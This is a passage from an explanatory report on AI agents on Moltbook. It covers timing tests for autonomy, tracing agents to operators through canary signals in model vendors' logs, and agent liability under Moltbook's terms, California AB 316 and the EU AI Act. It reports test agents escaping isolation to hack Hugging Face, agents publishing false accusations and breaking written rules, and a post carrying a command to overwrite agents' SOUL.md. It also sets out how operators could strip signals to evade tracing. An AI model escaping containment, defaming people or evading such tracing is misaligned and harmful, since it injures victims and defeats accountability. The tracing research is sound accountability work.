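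In the first version, Li called the origin of the anti-human posts unclear. Li changed this verdict because their share of all posts fell sharply after the restart, which Li took as a sign that they had depended on people. But a topic's share also falls when the number of unrelated posts rises. In February, agents began publishing huge numbers of short coded posts to claim cryptocurrency tokens, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* classifies 96 percent of the posts on February 9 as this type. These posts could have reduced the share of all six topics even if agents discussed those topics as much as before.

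Li also points to the first consciousness post, which connected error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers this more typical of a careful human, but a language model can easily write such a post. The post's author was probably an agent called Dominus, which had published a post titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". Lewis found that on the same night, Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, so software was clearly publishing for that account. Lewis argues that similar speeds in three other agents rule out human puppeteers. Such speeds rule out a person typing each comment, but an operator could still have told an agent what to write about.

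The evidence on Crustafarianism fits Li's sceptical view better. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between agents, finds that a single agent wrote most of the posts about it. Some of those posts included a command that would replace an agent's SOUL.md and memory with the religion's text, but other agents repeated the command in fewer than ten posts. People who saw the religion's website may also have passed it on to their agents. Crustafarianism was therefore far from a mass conversion, but the evidence doesn't show whether a person was steering the agent that promoted it.

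### Four accounts and a third of the comments

Li's best evidence of manipulation comes from four accounts and doesn't depend on the coefficient. EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4 percent of those in the first data set. Almost all of their comments with a readable timestamp were posted on February 5. On the 877 posts where two or more of the accounts commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

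Li concludes that one person controlled all four. The accounts were certainly automated, and the shared burst makes coordination likely. A single operator is harder to establish, because separate programs watching the same list of new posts would also comment at nearly the same time. In the second version, Li found that the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of other agents, which could mean several operators or one using many different prompts.

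The 32 percent figure also needs care because it is a share of only the comments Li collected. Two larger data sets contain 2.2 million and 4.4 million comments from Moltbook's busiest day. The four accounts' known comments from February 5 would be between 3 and 5 percent of those totals, though Li may have missed some of their comments too.

The flood doesn't fit neatly into either of Li's categories. A person presumably decided to flood the site, but software then wrote and posted more than 100,000 comments in a day without anyone choosing each one.

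### Scheduled agents with irregular timing

Li's method assumes that an agent left alone posts regularly. But a heartbeat only makes an agent check the site regularly, and the agent may decide not to post. An agent that checks exactly every four hours and posts in a random half of its checks would have a coefficient of about 0.71, in the unclear range, even though nobody prompts it. In general, the coefficient is √(1 − p), where p is the share of checks that lead to a post, so such an agent would count as autonomous only if it posted in more than three quarters of its checks.

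Skipped checks alone can't raise the coefficient above 1, but interruptions can, as the outage example shows. Lewis lists other ordinary causes of irregular timing, such as replies to mentions, retries after a rate limit, a laptop that shuts down, and an operator who runs out of tokens. Wilson and colleagues scheduled a session every 20 minutes for their thirteen agents, but some sessions ran into server or rate limits, and the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different interval. This changed when the agents posted, but the researchers didn't tell the agents what to say.

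Including comments makes a scheduled agent look even less regular. If it wakes every half hour and writes three comments within a few seconds, its coefficient of variation is about 1.4. This is a reason to use only post times, as Li did in the second version.

*Form Without Function* applies the same measure to posts and comments together and draws the opposite conclusion. Of the 100 most active agents still running at the end of the study, 99 had irregular timing. The busiest had taken 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. The researchers see these bursts, separated by long pauses, as a clear sign of automation. They are right about these agents, since no person could act that fast, but these are extreme cases. Most of the agents Li classified posted far less, and their irregular gaps could have come from either a person or a program.

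### Regular posts that a person planned

Li argues that regular timing is hard to fake because a person would have to keep it up for dozens of posts. That is true of someone posting by hand, but anyone who can run OpenClaw can also use its scheduler. An operator who wants to promote a coin could schedule a job to run every four hours with the instruction "post something enthusiastic about this coin". The posts would be almost perfectly regular, and Li's method would class the agent as autonomous.

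An operator can also steer an agent long before it posts. *When Agents Talk* describes Moltbook agents as closer to programmable personas than to independent actors, because operators write the agents' configuration files. An agent that follows a hostile SOUL.md on a strict schedule posts at regular times, but its hostility still came from a person. An operator who types "go and look at Moltbook" at odd hours makes the timing irregular but leaves every word to the agent.

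Lewis writes that "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." This is a fair rule for deciding whether software published a post, but it doesn't help decide whose idea the post was, which is what people wanted to know about the manifestos. The record of MJ Rathbun's round-the-clock activity had the same limit.

### Studies that don't classify accounts

Most later researchers have been more cautious. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* covers far more data than Li's paper but doesn't classify agents as autonomous or human-directed, because Moltbook doesn't verify who or what is posting. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) presents its results as patterns on the site, not as evidence about independent agents, because one person may run several accounts or imitate an agent.

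Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied 15 days in April and May, when the busiest account published 6,384 posts, or one every 3.4 minutes. They accept such volume as evidence of automation but don't label individual accounts. They also doubt that an account is always the right unit to count, because one program may run several personas. If so, measuring each persona's timing separately would capture only part of the program's schedule.

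*Manufactured Authenticity* (2026) uses Li's measure to study online markets but treats regular timing only as "automation-consistent behavior", which is about as much as the measure can support. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) instead assumes that no human users take part in Moltbook's conversations. That assumption is hard to defend after a breach that let anyone with a leaked key post as an agent.

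Because these studies are cautious, readers can't learn from them whether a worrying post came from an agent or its operator. Li at least proposed a method others could check, published the code, and acknowledged having no set of agents whose operators had disclosed which posts they prompted.

Researchers could build such a set fairly cheaply by running several hundred agents on known schedules and prompting a random half of them by hand at irregular times. They could then count how many the method classified correctly. The agents would need to run for weeks, and some would need to skip checks and lose their connection, as real agents do. Researchers could first test the method on Wilson and colleagues' agents, because that team knows when it restarted each one and that nobody chose its posts.

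Even a method that passed this test would give only a probability for any one account. To find out whether a person asked for a particular post, an investigator needs an audit record from the operator's side, which Moltbook doesn't have.

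## Tracing an agent to its operator through the model vendor's logs

An investigator has to find an agent's operator before asking to see the operator's records, and the agent's posts rarely identify the operator. If the agent runs on a hosted model, the model vendor may have a log of the agent's calls and the account that made them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) proposes a way to search those logs for the agent behind a particular act.

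### Why neither side can make the connection

A person harmed by an agent can see what it did but not which account pays for the model, while the vendor can see the account but not what the agent does elsewhere. Chocron and colleagues propose a method for linking the agent's actions to an account at a vendor. Identifying the person behind that account usually takes another step.

The usual ways of tracing someone online are not enough to identify an agent's operator. An internet address may lead only to a hosting company. A platform can identify the account an agent posts from, but the operator may have opened it with a throwaway email address. Tests of timing or writing style, such as Li's, can suggest that a program is posting, but not who runs it. Watermarks, which are statistical patterns hidden in a model's text, show at most which model wrote a post, and many operators share a model.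 A court can order a vendor to name a customer, but investigators must first know which vendor and roughly which session to ask about.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, investigated the same attack without knowing it. Agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had escaped an isolated test system and broken into Hugging Face. About 700 agents attacked it over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

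Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion. On July 16, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the attackers had used a vendor's model or an open-weight one.

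OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, six days after the break-in ended. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials during their investigation and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. On July 20 they concluded that the two cases were probably the same, and they announced this the next day. Hugging Face had already begun reconstructing the attack "when our teams connected" (OpenAI, 2026).

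This attack should have been easy to trace, because OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator and had records of what its agents had done. The companies still took a week to connect the attack to its source, and they did so after one contacted the other about exposed credentials. Someone harmed by an ordinary customer's agent can't expect the vendor to contact them.

### How the search works

Chocron and colleagues propose putting a distinctive signal, which they call a canary, in the agent's input so that the vendor can search for it.

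Suppose the plant nursery from the earlier example can't find out who runs the agent that accused it of selling diseased hedges. The agent still reads the gardening forum every half hour.

1. **An authorised body places a signal.** The nursery complains to a body whose requests the vendors have agreed to accept, such as a law-enforcement agency. With the forum's help, the body adds a reply to the thread: "Which hedges were these? My order number was K7Q2XM." The code is random.
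2. **The body notes the time.** The forum's server records that the agent's account fetched the thread at 14:30:07.
3. **The body asks the vendors to search.** It doesn't know which company hosts the model, so it sends the code and the time to every vendor that takes part.
4. **Each vendor searches a narrow window of its logs.** It looks only at what customers sent to its models within, say, two minutes of 14:30:07. One vendor finds a session that contains the code, and the log shows which account it belongs to.
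5. **That vendor responds.** It can warn the operator, suspend the account, or give the account details to the body if the law allows.

The signal works without the agent's cooperation because the code reaches the vendor along with everything else in the agent's context. Unlike prompt injection, the signal contains no instruction, so it shouldn't change what the agent does.

In the nursery's case, a warning would probably be enough. The vendor could forward the complaint without telling the nursery who the gardener is, and the gardener could then use the agent's audit record to find out where the false claim came from.

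On a public forum, other agents may also read the thread. If 40 of them use the same vendor and fetch the thread during the window, the code will appear in 40 sessions besides the suspect's. The forum could prevent this by adding the code only to the copy it sends to the suspect account.

The body also needs to know where the agent will look next, unless the agent accepts messages and the body can write to it directly. Chocron and colleagues distinguish agents that keep returning to one place, agents that follow a foreseeable sequence (such as writing to each employee of a company in turn), and agents that only choose similar targets. An agent with a heartbeat is one of the easiest to reach, because it returns to the same site on a schedule.

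If an agent has published a post, the vendor might not need a planted signal. The logs that Chocron and colleagues describe also contain the model's replies, so the vendor could search those for a distinctive sentence from the post. This could find an agent that has already stopped running, if the vendor still had the log and the operator's software hadn't reworded the post before publishing it.

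### Codes and habits of style

The order number is a lexical signal, an exact string of characters that the vendor can search for. Other lexical signals include invented product numbers and file names. A semantic signal is a feature of meaning or style that the vendor finds with a classifier, a program trained to recognise it. For example, in one of Chocron and colleagues' sample conversations, a prospective gym member keeps adding asides in brackets. In another, forum members keep explaining what an investment fund is not before saying what it is.

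An operator who wants to avoid being traced can have a program reword everything before it reaches the vendor's model. If the program changes even one character of a code, an exact search for it will fail. A topic, an emotional tone or a way of arguing is more likely to survive a faithful rewording because it doesn't depend on particular words.

The operator could go further and remove anything that looks like a signal. Chocron and colleagues therefore recommend "utility-bearing" signals, which the agent needs for its work. A scam agent that can't see a victim's order number, or tell that the victim is angry, will reply badly. The operator doesn't know which conversations contain a signal, so the program would have to remove such details from all of them, including those with real victims.

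### Estimating chance matches

The code in the nursery example has six characters, each chosen from 26 letters and 10 digits, which gives 36⁶ = 2,176,782,336 possible codes. Suppose the vendor searches ten million calls and each contains one random code of the same kind. The expected number of chance matches is 10,000,000 / 2,176,782,336, or about 0.0046, so about one search in 218 would find an unrelated call.

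Real calls can contain many order numbers, links and file names. If each call had 1,000 places where six random characters might match, the vendor should expect 4.6 chance matches per search. A ten-character code would reduce this to about three per million searches, so a body that uses codes should make them longer. The vendor should also count sessions rather than calls, because the framework resends the context with every call and the right session would otherwise appear many times.

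Semantic signals need a different rule because they also occur by chance. Many people write asides in brackets, for example. The body chooses k signals at random from a prepared list and places them all, and the vendor counts a session as a match if it contains at least m of them. Suppose k is 20, m is 7, and each signal appears in 5 percent of unrelated sessions, independently of the others. About 3 in 100,000 unrelated sessions will then match, while the right session will still match if up to 13 of its 20 signals are lost.

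A higher m gives fewer false matches but makes evasion easier. Suppose the operator knows the whole list, but not which signals the body chose, and removes r of them. The chance that exactly x of the chosen signals are among those removed is

P(X = x) = C(k, x) · C(n − k, r − x) / C(n, r),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The operator escapes if X is at least k − m + 1.

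With a list of 50 signals, of which the body places 25 and requires 18, an operator who removes eight escapes only if all eight were among the 25. The chance of that is 0.2 percent. If the operator removes 20, it rises to 93 percent. If the body required only five matches, removing 20 would never be enough, because at least five signals would always remain. (Chocron and colleagues use an approximation that gives 0.38 percent for the first case. They also give 0.25 percent for the last, where the exact formula gives zero.)

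Whether the method works against a determined operator depends on how much worse an agent performs when the operator removes 20 of 50 kinds of ordinary detail, and the formula doesn't measure that.

### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on conversations, web pages and hacking exercises. They generated the conversations with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, using 21 harmless and 21 malicious scenarios. When the text reached the model unchanged, the search found nearly every code and produced almost no false matches. This result matters most for an operator like the gardener, who isn't trying to hide.

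Rewording made the codes unreliable. About 20 percent survived in the main results, although an appendix reports around 60 percent for codes that fit the conversation. The researchers had told the rewording program to keep reference codes, so the small model that did the rewording probably removed many of them by mistake.

Semantic signals did better, as the results for whole sessions show.

| Setting | Signals needed | Found, text unchanged | Found, text reworded | False matches |
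|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one chats | 7 of 20 | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 3 of 5 | Nearly 100% | 82% | None in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking exercises | 1 of 5 | 100% | 100% | Close to none |

Forum threads, which most resemble an agent's posts on Moltbook, were harder to trace. A habit of style is more likely to turn up by chance in a long thread, so the researchers had to require about 13 of the 20 signals to keep false matches near 1 percent. At that threshold, the search found about 73 percent of the right sessions.

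A false-match rate of 1 percent is too high for a large vendor to act on matches automatically. If 100,000 sessions were active during the window, about 1,000 unrelated ones would match along with the right one. The rate is also far above the 3 in 100,000 expected if the signals were independent, perhaps because people with one stylistic habit often have others. The 1 percent figure is a rough estimate, since the test conversations came from only about 210 originals. Chocron and colleagues propose that the vendor rank the matches and pass a short list to its staff, who could then check whether the model in each session had written the harmful text.

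The result for web pages looks better, with no false matches in 7,000 pages, but it is still compatible with a true rate as high as 1 in 2,300. At that rate, a million sessions would produce more than 400 false matches.

The figure of over 97 percent for reworded chats comes from an easy test, because the program had not been instructed to remove habits of style. For web pages, the program was given the types of signal to expect and tried to remove them, and the search found fewer of the right sessions.

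An agent's own software can also remove a signal by accident. Chocron and colleagues put codes in 10,000 real web pages and extracted the text in seven ways, as different agents might. In the harshest test, a language model chose which content to keep. An invented book number in the visible text survived 84.5 percent of the time, while codes in the page's hidden metadata survived at most 12 percent. A body that doesn't know how an agent reads pages should put the signal in the visible text.

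The hacking exercises provide the best evidence that evasion makes an agent worse at its task. An agent tried to solve 15 small web-security puzzles while a program that knew about the codes tried to remove them from everything the agent read. The agent's success rate fell from 51 percent of runs to 9 percent, and 77 percent of the codes in file names still got through. With semantic signals, the success rate fell only from 42 to 31 percent, a difference that could be due to chance with 45 runs in each group. Both agents ran on a small model, and a better rewording program might harm the agent's work less.

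The researchers also timed exact searches of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions. The time rose in proportion to the number of sessions, and searching the text as tokens, the form in which vendors process it, took about half as long as searching it letter by letter. Search time therefore depends on how many sessions the vendor handled during the window, not on the size of the whole log. A large vendor could split the work among many machines, although the test was small, with at most 13,000 sessions. Semantic signals take more computation to find because the vendor has to run a classifier on every session in the window.

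### Agents that the search can't find

If an operator runs the model on their own computer, no vendor has a log. Chocron and colleagues argue that even serious attackers often rely on vendors, because hosted models are more capable. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about thirty targets. That is a reasonable argument about hacking, but an agent doesn't need an especially capable model to harass someone or flood a forum.

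An operator can also spread an agent's calls over several vendors, as MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator did. The body then has to ask all of them, and the agent may read the signal through one vendor's model and write its posts with another's. If no vendor finds a match, the body can't tell whether the agent runs on a private computer, uses a vendor that doesn't take part, or removed the signal. Some operators buy access through a reseller of many models. The original vendor would then find only the reseller's account, and the reseller would have to search its own logs.

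The search fails if the agent never reads the signal. An agent that sends one abusive message and shuts down leaves the body no time to plant one. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not fully test agents whose next move is uncertain. The vendor may also delete the log too soon, since their design requires only temporary storage.

Even a correct match may point to the wrong person. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its API keys for public models in March. If they had used the key to run an agent, the vendor's log would have shown METR's account. A stranger can also take control of an honest operator's agent through prompt injection, but then the log should help clear the operator, because the planted instructions would be in the same session.

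### Privacy and misuse by the requesting body

Each search covers the sessions of everyone who used the vendor during the window, and those sessions may include medical details, work documents and private messages. An exact search for a code reveals little about unrelated customers, because the software can be set to report only the matches. A search for writing style is more intrusive because it analyses how every customer writes. At a false-match rate of 1 percent, it also sends many innocent customers' sessions to the vendor's staff.

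The method used to trace an agent can also reveal who reads a web page. Suppose a government agency places a code on a banned newspaper's website and asks vendors which sessions contain it. Vendors that complied would give the agency a list of people whose agents or chatbots had read that page.

Chocron and colleagues recognise the risk of surveillance and retaliation. They propose accepting requests only from registered bodies with a legitimate reason, logging each request, and having the vendor review it before disclosing anyone's identity. These rules are sensible, but they depend on the vendor being honest and willing to refuse requests, which may be hard when the request comes from its own government. They also don't cover a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, where the vendor would have had to investigate itself. Vendors could also search for a code only if the platform confirms that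 it sent the code to the suspect account and nobody else. This would prevent the search for the newspaper's readers but still allow the nursery's search.

### Registering agents instead

The alternative is to have agents identify themselves before they act. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), one of several calls for this, proposes giving every agent a unique identifier. SpruceID, which builds digital identity software, sent the comments to NIST, the US standards agency. Platforms can also verify the operator's account, as Moltbook does when a person claims an agent.

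| Method | What must be in place | Covers self-hosted models | Who learns the operator's identity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal in the vendor's logs | Logs, and vendors that accept requests | No | The vendor, and the requesting body if the law allows | The agent must read the signal |
| Registered agent identifier | A registry, and platforms that check it | Yes | The registry, and perhaps every platform | Operators who don't register |
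| Verified operator account | An identity check by each platform | Yes | The platform | Throwaway accounts and stolen keys |

Registration identifies an operator faster than a log search, without anyone looking through other customers' sessions. It works well for operators who are willing to be found, who probably account for most accidental harm. Operators who don't want to be found will register only if platforms turn unregistered agents away, and a platform can't always tell an agent from a person. Chocron and colleagues also object that agents would constantly expose their operators' identities, though only a few agents ever cause harm. A registry could reduce this problem by keeping names secret and revealing one only after a proper legal request.

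Verified accounts are easier to introduce because each platform can act alone, but they are weaker. Moltbook's check shows only that somebody with an X account once accepted the agent, and most of its registered agents haven't passed that check.

Standards work was still at an early stage in late 2026. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST (2026) asked the public about identifying agents, authorising them and auditing what they do, and about non-repudiation, which means keeping evidence strong enough that nobody can later deny an action. In a later post, NIST noted that many of the problems people raised have troubled identity systems for decades.

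In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a November 10 conference session, Galluzzo (2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 responses but still calls the demonstration project "planned". The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists it as soliciting comments, with a draft project description still to come.

The project also addresses a different problem from the nursery's. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the project's subject as agents that can access enterprise systems. A business can require every agent on its own network to carry an identifier and is mainly concerned with what each agent may do, while a forum has to deal with agents that strangers run.

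In a public comment titled *Re*, astral100 (2026) asked NIST to include decentralised identifiers for agents on open networks. An operator can create such an identifier without a central registry, and a platform can check that the same key holder is using it each time. This would help a forum recognise an agent that returned under a new username with its old identifier. The nursery would still need someone who could connect the identifier to a person.

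## Who answers for what an agent publishes: Moltbook's terms and the law

An injured person who has found the operator still has to show that the operator is liable. Moltbook's first terms made agents responsible for their own posts. In March 2026, less than seven weeks after the site opened, Moltbook changed the terms to make operators responsible. Neither version settles what a court would decide, because a website's terms bind only the people who accept them.

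### Moltbook's terms before and after the sale

Meta announced on March 10 that it had agreed to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Meta hired the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, and did not disclose the price, Fortune (2026) reported. Moltbook's terms at the time were five simple rules. According to DigitalToday, which cites Business Insider, they placed responsibility for a post on the AI that wrote it. In practice this left nobody responsible, because an agent has no money and cannot be sued.

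By March 16, Moltbook had replaced the rules with a detailed legal document. Its main clause, set in bold capitals and quoted in Financial Express' *How Meta's new terms of service for Moltbook*, denies agents any legal standing on the site and makes users "solely responsible" for whatever their agents do or fail to do. AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules* says this applies whether or not the agent acted autonomously. Metro Libre's *Moltbook actualiza sus condiciones para responsabilizar a los usuarios* adds that it also applies regardless of how closely the user supervised the agent or what they knew or intended. Under these terms, the bookkeeper would be responsible for the post about her thyroid treatment even though she never saw it.

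The document also requires users to be at least 13 or to have a parent's permission, and lets Moltbook suspend a user without owing them anything.

The new terms are more realistic than the old ones, since an operator can change an agent's settings and can pay for damage. But it is hard to justify holding operators "solely" responsible when Moltbook writes the heartbeat instructions that agents fetch. If a careless edit to those instructions led agents to publish private details, the terms would still make each operator solely responsible.

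### What a contract can do for an outsider

Suppose the gardening forum from the earlier example has a clause like Moltbook's. The gardener's agent accused a plant nursery of selling diseased box hedges, and the nursery has traced the post to the gardener. The forum can use the clause to justify suspending the gardener's account. If the forum had to compensate the nursery, it might also cite the clause when trying to recover the money from the gardener.

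The clause helps the nursery much less, because the nursery is not a party to the contract, and an outsider can usually enforce a contract only if the parties intended it to benefit that outsider. The forum and the gardener can use the clause to divide responsibility between themselves, but not to cancel the nursery's right to sue either of them.

The nursery might be able to use the clause as evidence. Someone who has accepted responsibility for an agent's autonomous actions can't easily tell a court that they never expected it to act autonomously. But the nursery would have to prove that this person accepted the terms, which could be difficult on Moltbook because most agents there are unclaimed. An operator may also be 13 years old, and in many places a child can cancel most contracts.

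The bookkeeper is in a weaker position than the nursery because she is both the operator and the victim. If she accepted the terms, Moltbook can use them directly against any claim she makes.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred operators from defending themselves in court by arguing that their agent acted on its own. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, added this rule to the state's Civil Code. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted" and reports that some AI developers had tried to use this defence.

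An injured person still needs a claim under existing law, such as California's general rule on negligence, because AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, the negligence rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. AB 316 also doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, raise other defences, and argue that someone else was partly or wholly at fault.

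| What the gardener might argue | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to post this by itself, so I'm not liable | No |
| Nobody could have foreseen this kind of post | Yes |
| The nursery lost its customers for another reason | Yes |
| A stranger planted the claim to mislead my agent | Yes, as evidence of the stranger's fault |
| The accusation is true | Yes |

The first two arguments are similar. A gardener who tells the court that nobody could have predicted the agent's decision is using the agent's autonomy to support a permitted argument about foreseeability. If courts accept this readily, AB 316 will change little. But the argument should become less convincing over time, because experiments have shown that agents often break written rules, and the attack on Scott Shambaugh made it widely known that agents can publish harmful posts.

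### The nursery's claim against the gardener

Suppose the nursery and the gardener are both in California and the accusation is false. The nursery would probably sue for defamation. It would have to show that the gardener published a false statement of fact about it, that the gardener was at fault, and usually that the post harmed it.

Publishing a statement, in this sense, means communicating it to someone other than the person or business it is about. Members of the forum read the post, so the nursery can easily show publication. Because the gardener opened the account, approved the schedule and gave the agent its key, a court would probably treat the agent as the gardener's tool, even if the gardener objected that they hadn't seen the text and so never communicated it. The law firm AMLEGALS reaches a similar result by calling the operator the agent's "principal", the legal term for someone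 who acts through another. The conclusion is sensible, but the comparison is imperfect because the law of principals and agents was made for people and companies, not software.

On Moltbook, publication would be harder to prove, because the only readers may be other agents. Defamation law protects reputation among people, so the nursery would probably need to find a person who read the accusation or heard it from an agent.

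The nursery must also prove fault. Because it is a private business, it would generally have to show at least negligence, meaning that the gardener didn't take reasonable care. The gardener's audit record would be important evidence, and a court could order the gardener to hand it over. It shows that the gardener asked the agent to post more often and let it publish without approval. In the gardener's favour, it also shows a rule in AGENTS.md against criticising a business without linking to a source. But the nursery seems to have the better case, because OpenClaw's own security guide describes such rules as soft guidance, and a court might well find that a careful person would not have relied on one.

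The result could be different if the agent had accused a well-known politician. In the United States, a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. An operator who never read the post had no view on whether it was true. AB 316 doesn't help the politician here, who has to prove knowledge or recklessness whatever defence the operator raises. This requirement therefore gives some protection to operators who don't read what their agents write. But a court may treat deliberately avoiding the truth as evidence of recklessness, and an operator who ignores a complaint would be in a much weaker position than one who never received any.

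Even a successful claim may not be worth much. Suppose the nursery's sales of box hedges fell from $9,000 in the month before the post to $5,000 in the month after. If sales at similar nurseries also fell by a third that month, about $3,000 of the $4,000 loss would have happened anyway, and the post can account for only $1,000. A lawyer would probably cost more than that. The nursery might still sue to clear its name, but many people with small losses would not.

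### The platform, the framework developer and the model vendor

The nursery could also sue the companies whose services the agent used.

| Party | Its part in the harm | The nursery's best argument | The main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Displayed the post | It left the post up after a complaint | US law generally protects platforms from liability for users' posts |
| Framework developer | Supplied the software and its default settings | The defaults let the agent post without approval | The gardener could have changed them |
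| Model vendor | Ran the model that wrote the accusation | It knew that its models sometimes state false claims as fact | It didn't choose the task or publish the text |

The platform's protection comes from Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, which generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that someone else supplied. The gardening forum only hosted the post, so Section 230 would probably defeat the nursery's claim. Moltbook would have a weaker defense if its heartbeat instructions had led an agent to publish something harmful, because Moltbook wrote those instructions. In the European Union, a hosting service can become liable if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly, so a complaint from the nursery would carry more weight there.

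OpenClaw's developers might argue that AB 316 doesn't cover them. The law defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and in an OpenClaw agent the model does that. A court could reply that the framework and the model form one system. The developers would still have a fairly strong defence, because they documented the approval settings and the gardener chose not to use them. Open-source licences usually also disclaim responsibility for damage, but like Moltbook's terms, they are agreements with users and don't bind the nursery.

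AB 316 clearly covers the model vendor, which developed the AI. The vendor's best defence is foreseeability. It received a request for a forum post, along with a memory file that already said the nursery's plants carried blight, and it had no practical way to check this. But the vendor's own model had probably written that false line. The nursery could argue that this is a product defect, not misuse. The nursery would have to show that the vendor could reasonably have prevented the error, which is hard for a single sentence among a huge number.

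If the gardener ran an open-weight model at home, the nursery would have no hosting company to sue, though it could in theory sue the model's developer.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

California's law applies after an agent has caused harm, while the European Union's AI Act sets requirements in advance. The Act distinguishes between the provider, who develops an AI system and offers it or puts it into use under their own name, and the deployer, who uses it under their own authority. A deployer is roughly an operator, except that the Act excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

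Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The overseers must be able to stop the system, and the design should help them avoid trusting its output too readily. Such help would address a real problem, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved.

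But few posting agents will have to meet this requirement. High-risk systems include those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those built into certain regulated products. An OpenClaw agent that screens job applicants could be high-risk, but an agent doesn't become high-risk just by commenting on a forum. Article 14 would not obviously have applied to MJ Rathbun, TomWikiAssist or the Moltbook agents, even if it had been in force.

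In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14, partly because technical standards and the national systems for checking compliance were late. Article 14 will apply to the sensitive uses from December 2, 2027 and to the regulated products from August 2, 2028.

Article 14 also requires only that people be able to oversee a system. A provider could build an excellent stop button and approval screen for a system that works mainly at night, when nobody may be there to use them. The Act separately requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them, but the gardener wouldn't have this duty either.

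### Disclosure under Article 50

Article 50, on transparency, covers posting agents much better, and it is already in force. It imposes three duties that matter here.

| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious | Provider | August 2, 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text and make it detectable | Provider | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
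| Label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | August 2, 2026 |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include social media bots and agents among the systems that must identify themselves. A provider that can't tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people should design it to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. An agent must also disclose the person it is acting for. If the gardener's agent had disclosed this, the nursery would not have needed to search a vendor's logs.

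This is an ambitious reading of the law. Conventus Law pointed out in its commentary on the draft guidelines that the Act never uses the word "agent", and that the Commission considered adding rules for agents to the July regulation but decided against it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

A name supplied by an agent also proves little, as Wikipedia's editors found with TomWikiAssist. Someone who wanted to harm a neighbour could tell an agent to give the neighbour's name. Disclosure works best when the platform has checked the name, and then it doesn't need the agent to supply it.

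The labelling duty doesn't cover many hobbyists, because they aren't deployers. The European Commission counts even deepfakes posted on social media in a personal capacity as personal use. A gardener who posts for fun would therefore have no duty to label the accusation. One who runs a paid garden design business through the same account probably would, if the post concerned a matter of public interest such as consumer safety. The provider's duties apply in both cases, even if the system is free and open-source. But developers of components that aren't themselves AI systems have no such duties, and OpenClaw may count as a component until an operator connects it to a model. If it does, it is hard to say who the provider is.

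### Text that only agents read

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the marking duty doesn't cover output that is "intended to be exclusively communicated from machine-to-machine", without any human exposure. This exclusion is reasonable for a request to a database, because nobody needs to recognise the request as AI writing.

Moltbook posts don't seem to qualify. They are meant for agents, but Moltbook invites people to watch and anyone can open a page and read them, so the text is exposed to humans even if no human reads a given post. The labelling duty similarly applies to text that a fairly large number of unrelated people could read. A private message between two agents would normally fall outside both duties.

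The exclusion works less well when a claim moves from one agent to another. Suppose agent A sends agent B an unmarked message with a false claim about the nursery, and B saves the claim to memory and later repeats it to its operator. B's reply may carry a mark showing that an AI wrote it, but the mark won't show that the claim came from another agent. The Commission wants agents to identify themselves to their operators at key steps, including when they rely on other AI systems' output, but a provider could do this with a general notice. A notice that some information may have come from other AI systems wouldn't help an operator find the false line in MEMORY.md.

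### Text under human editorial control

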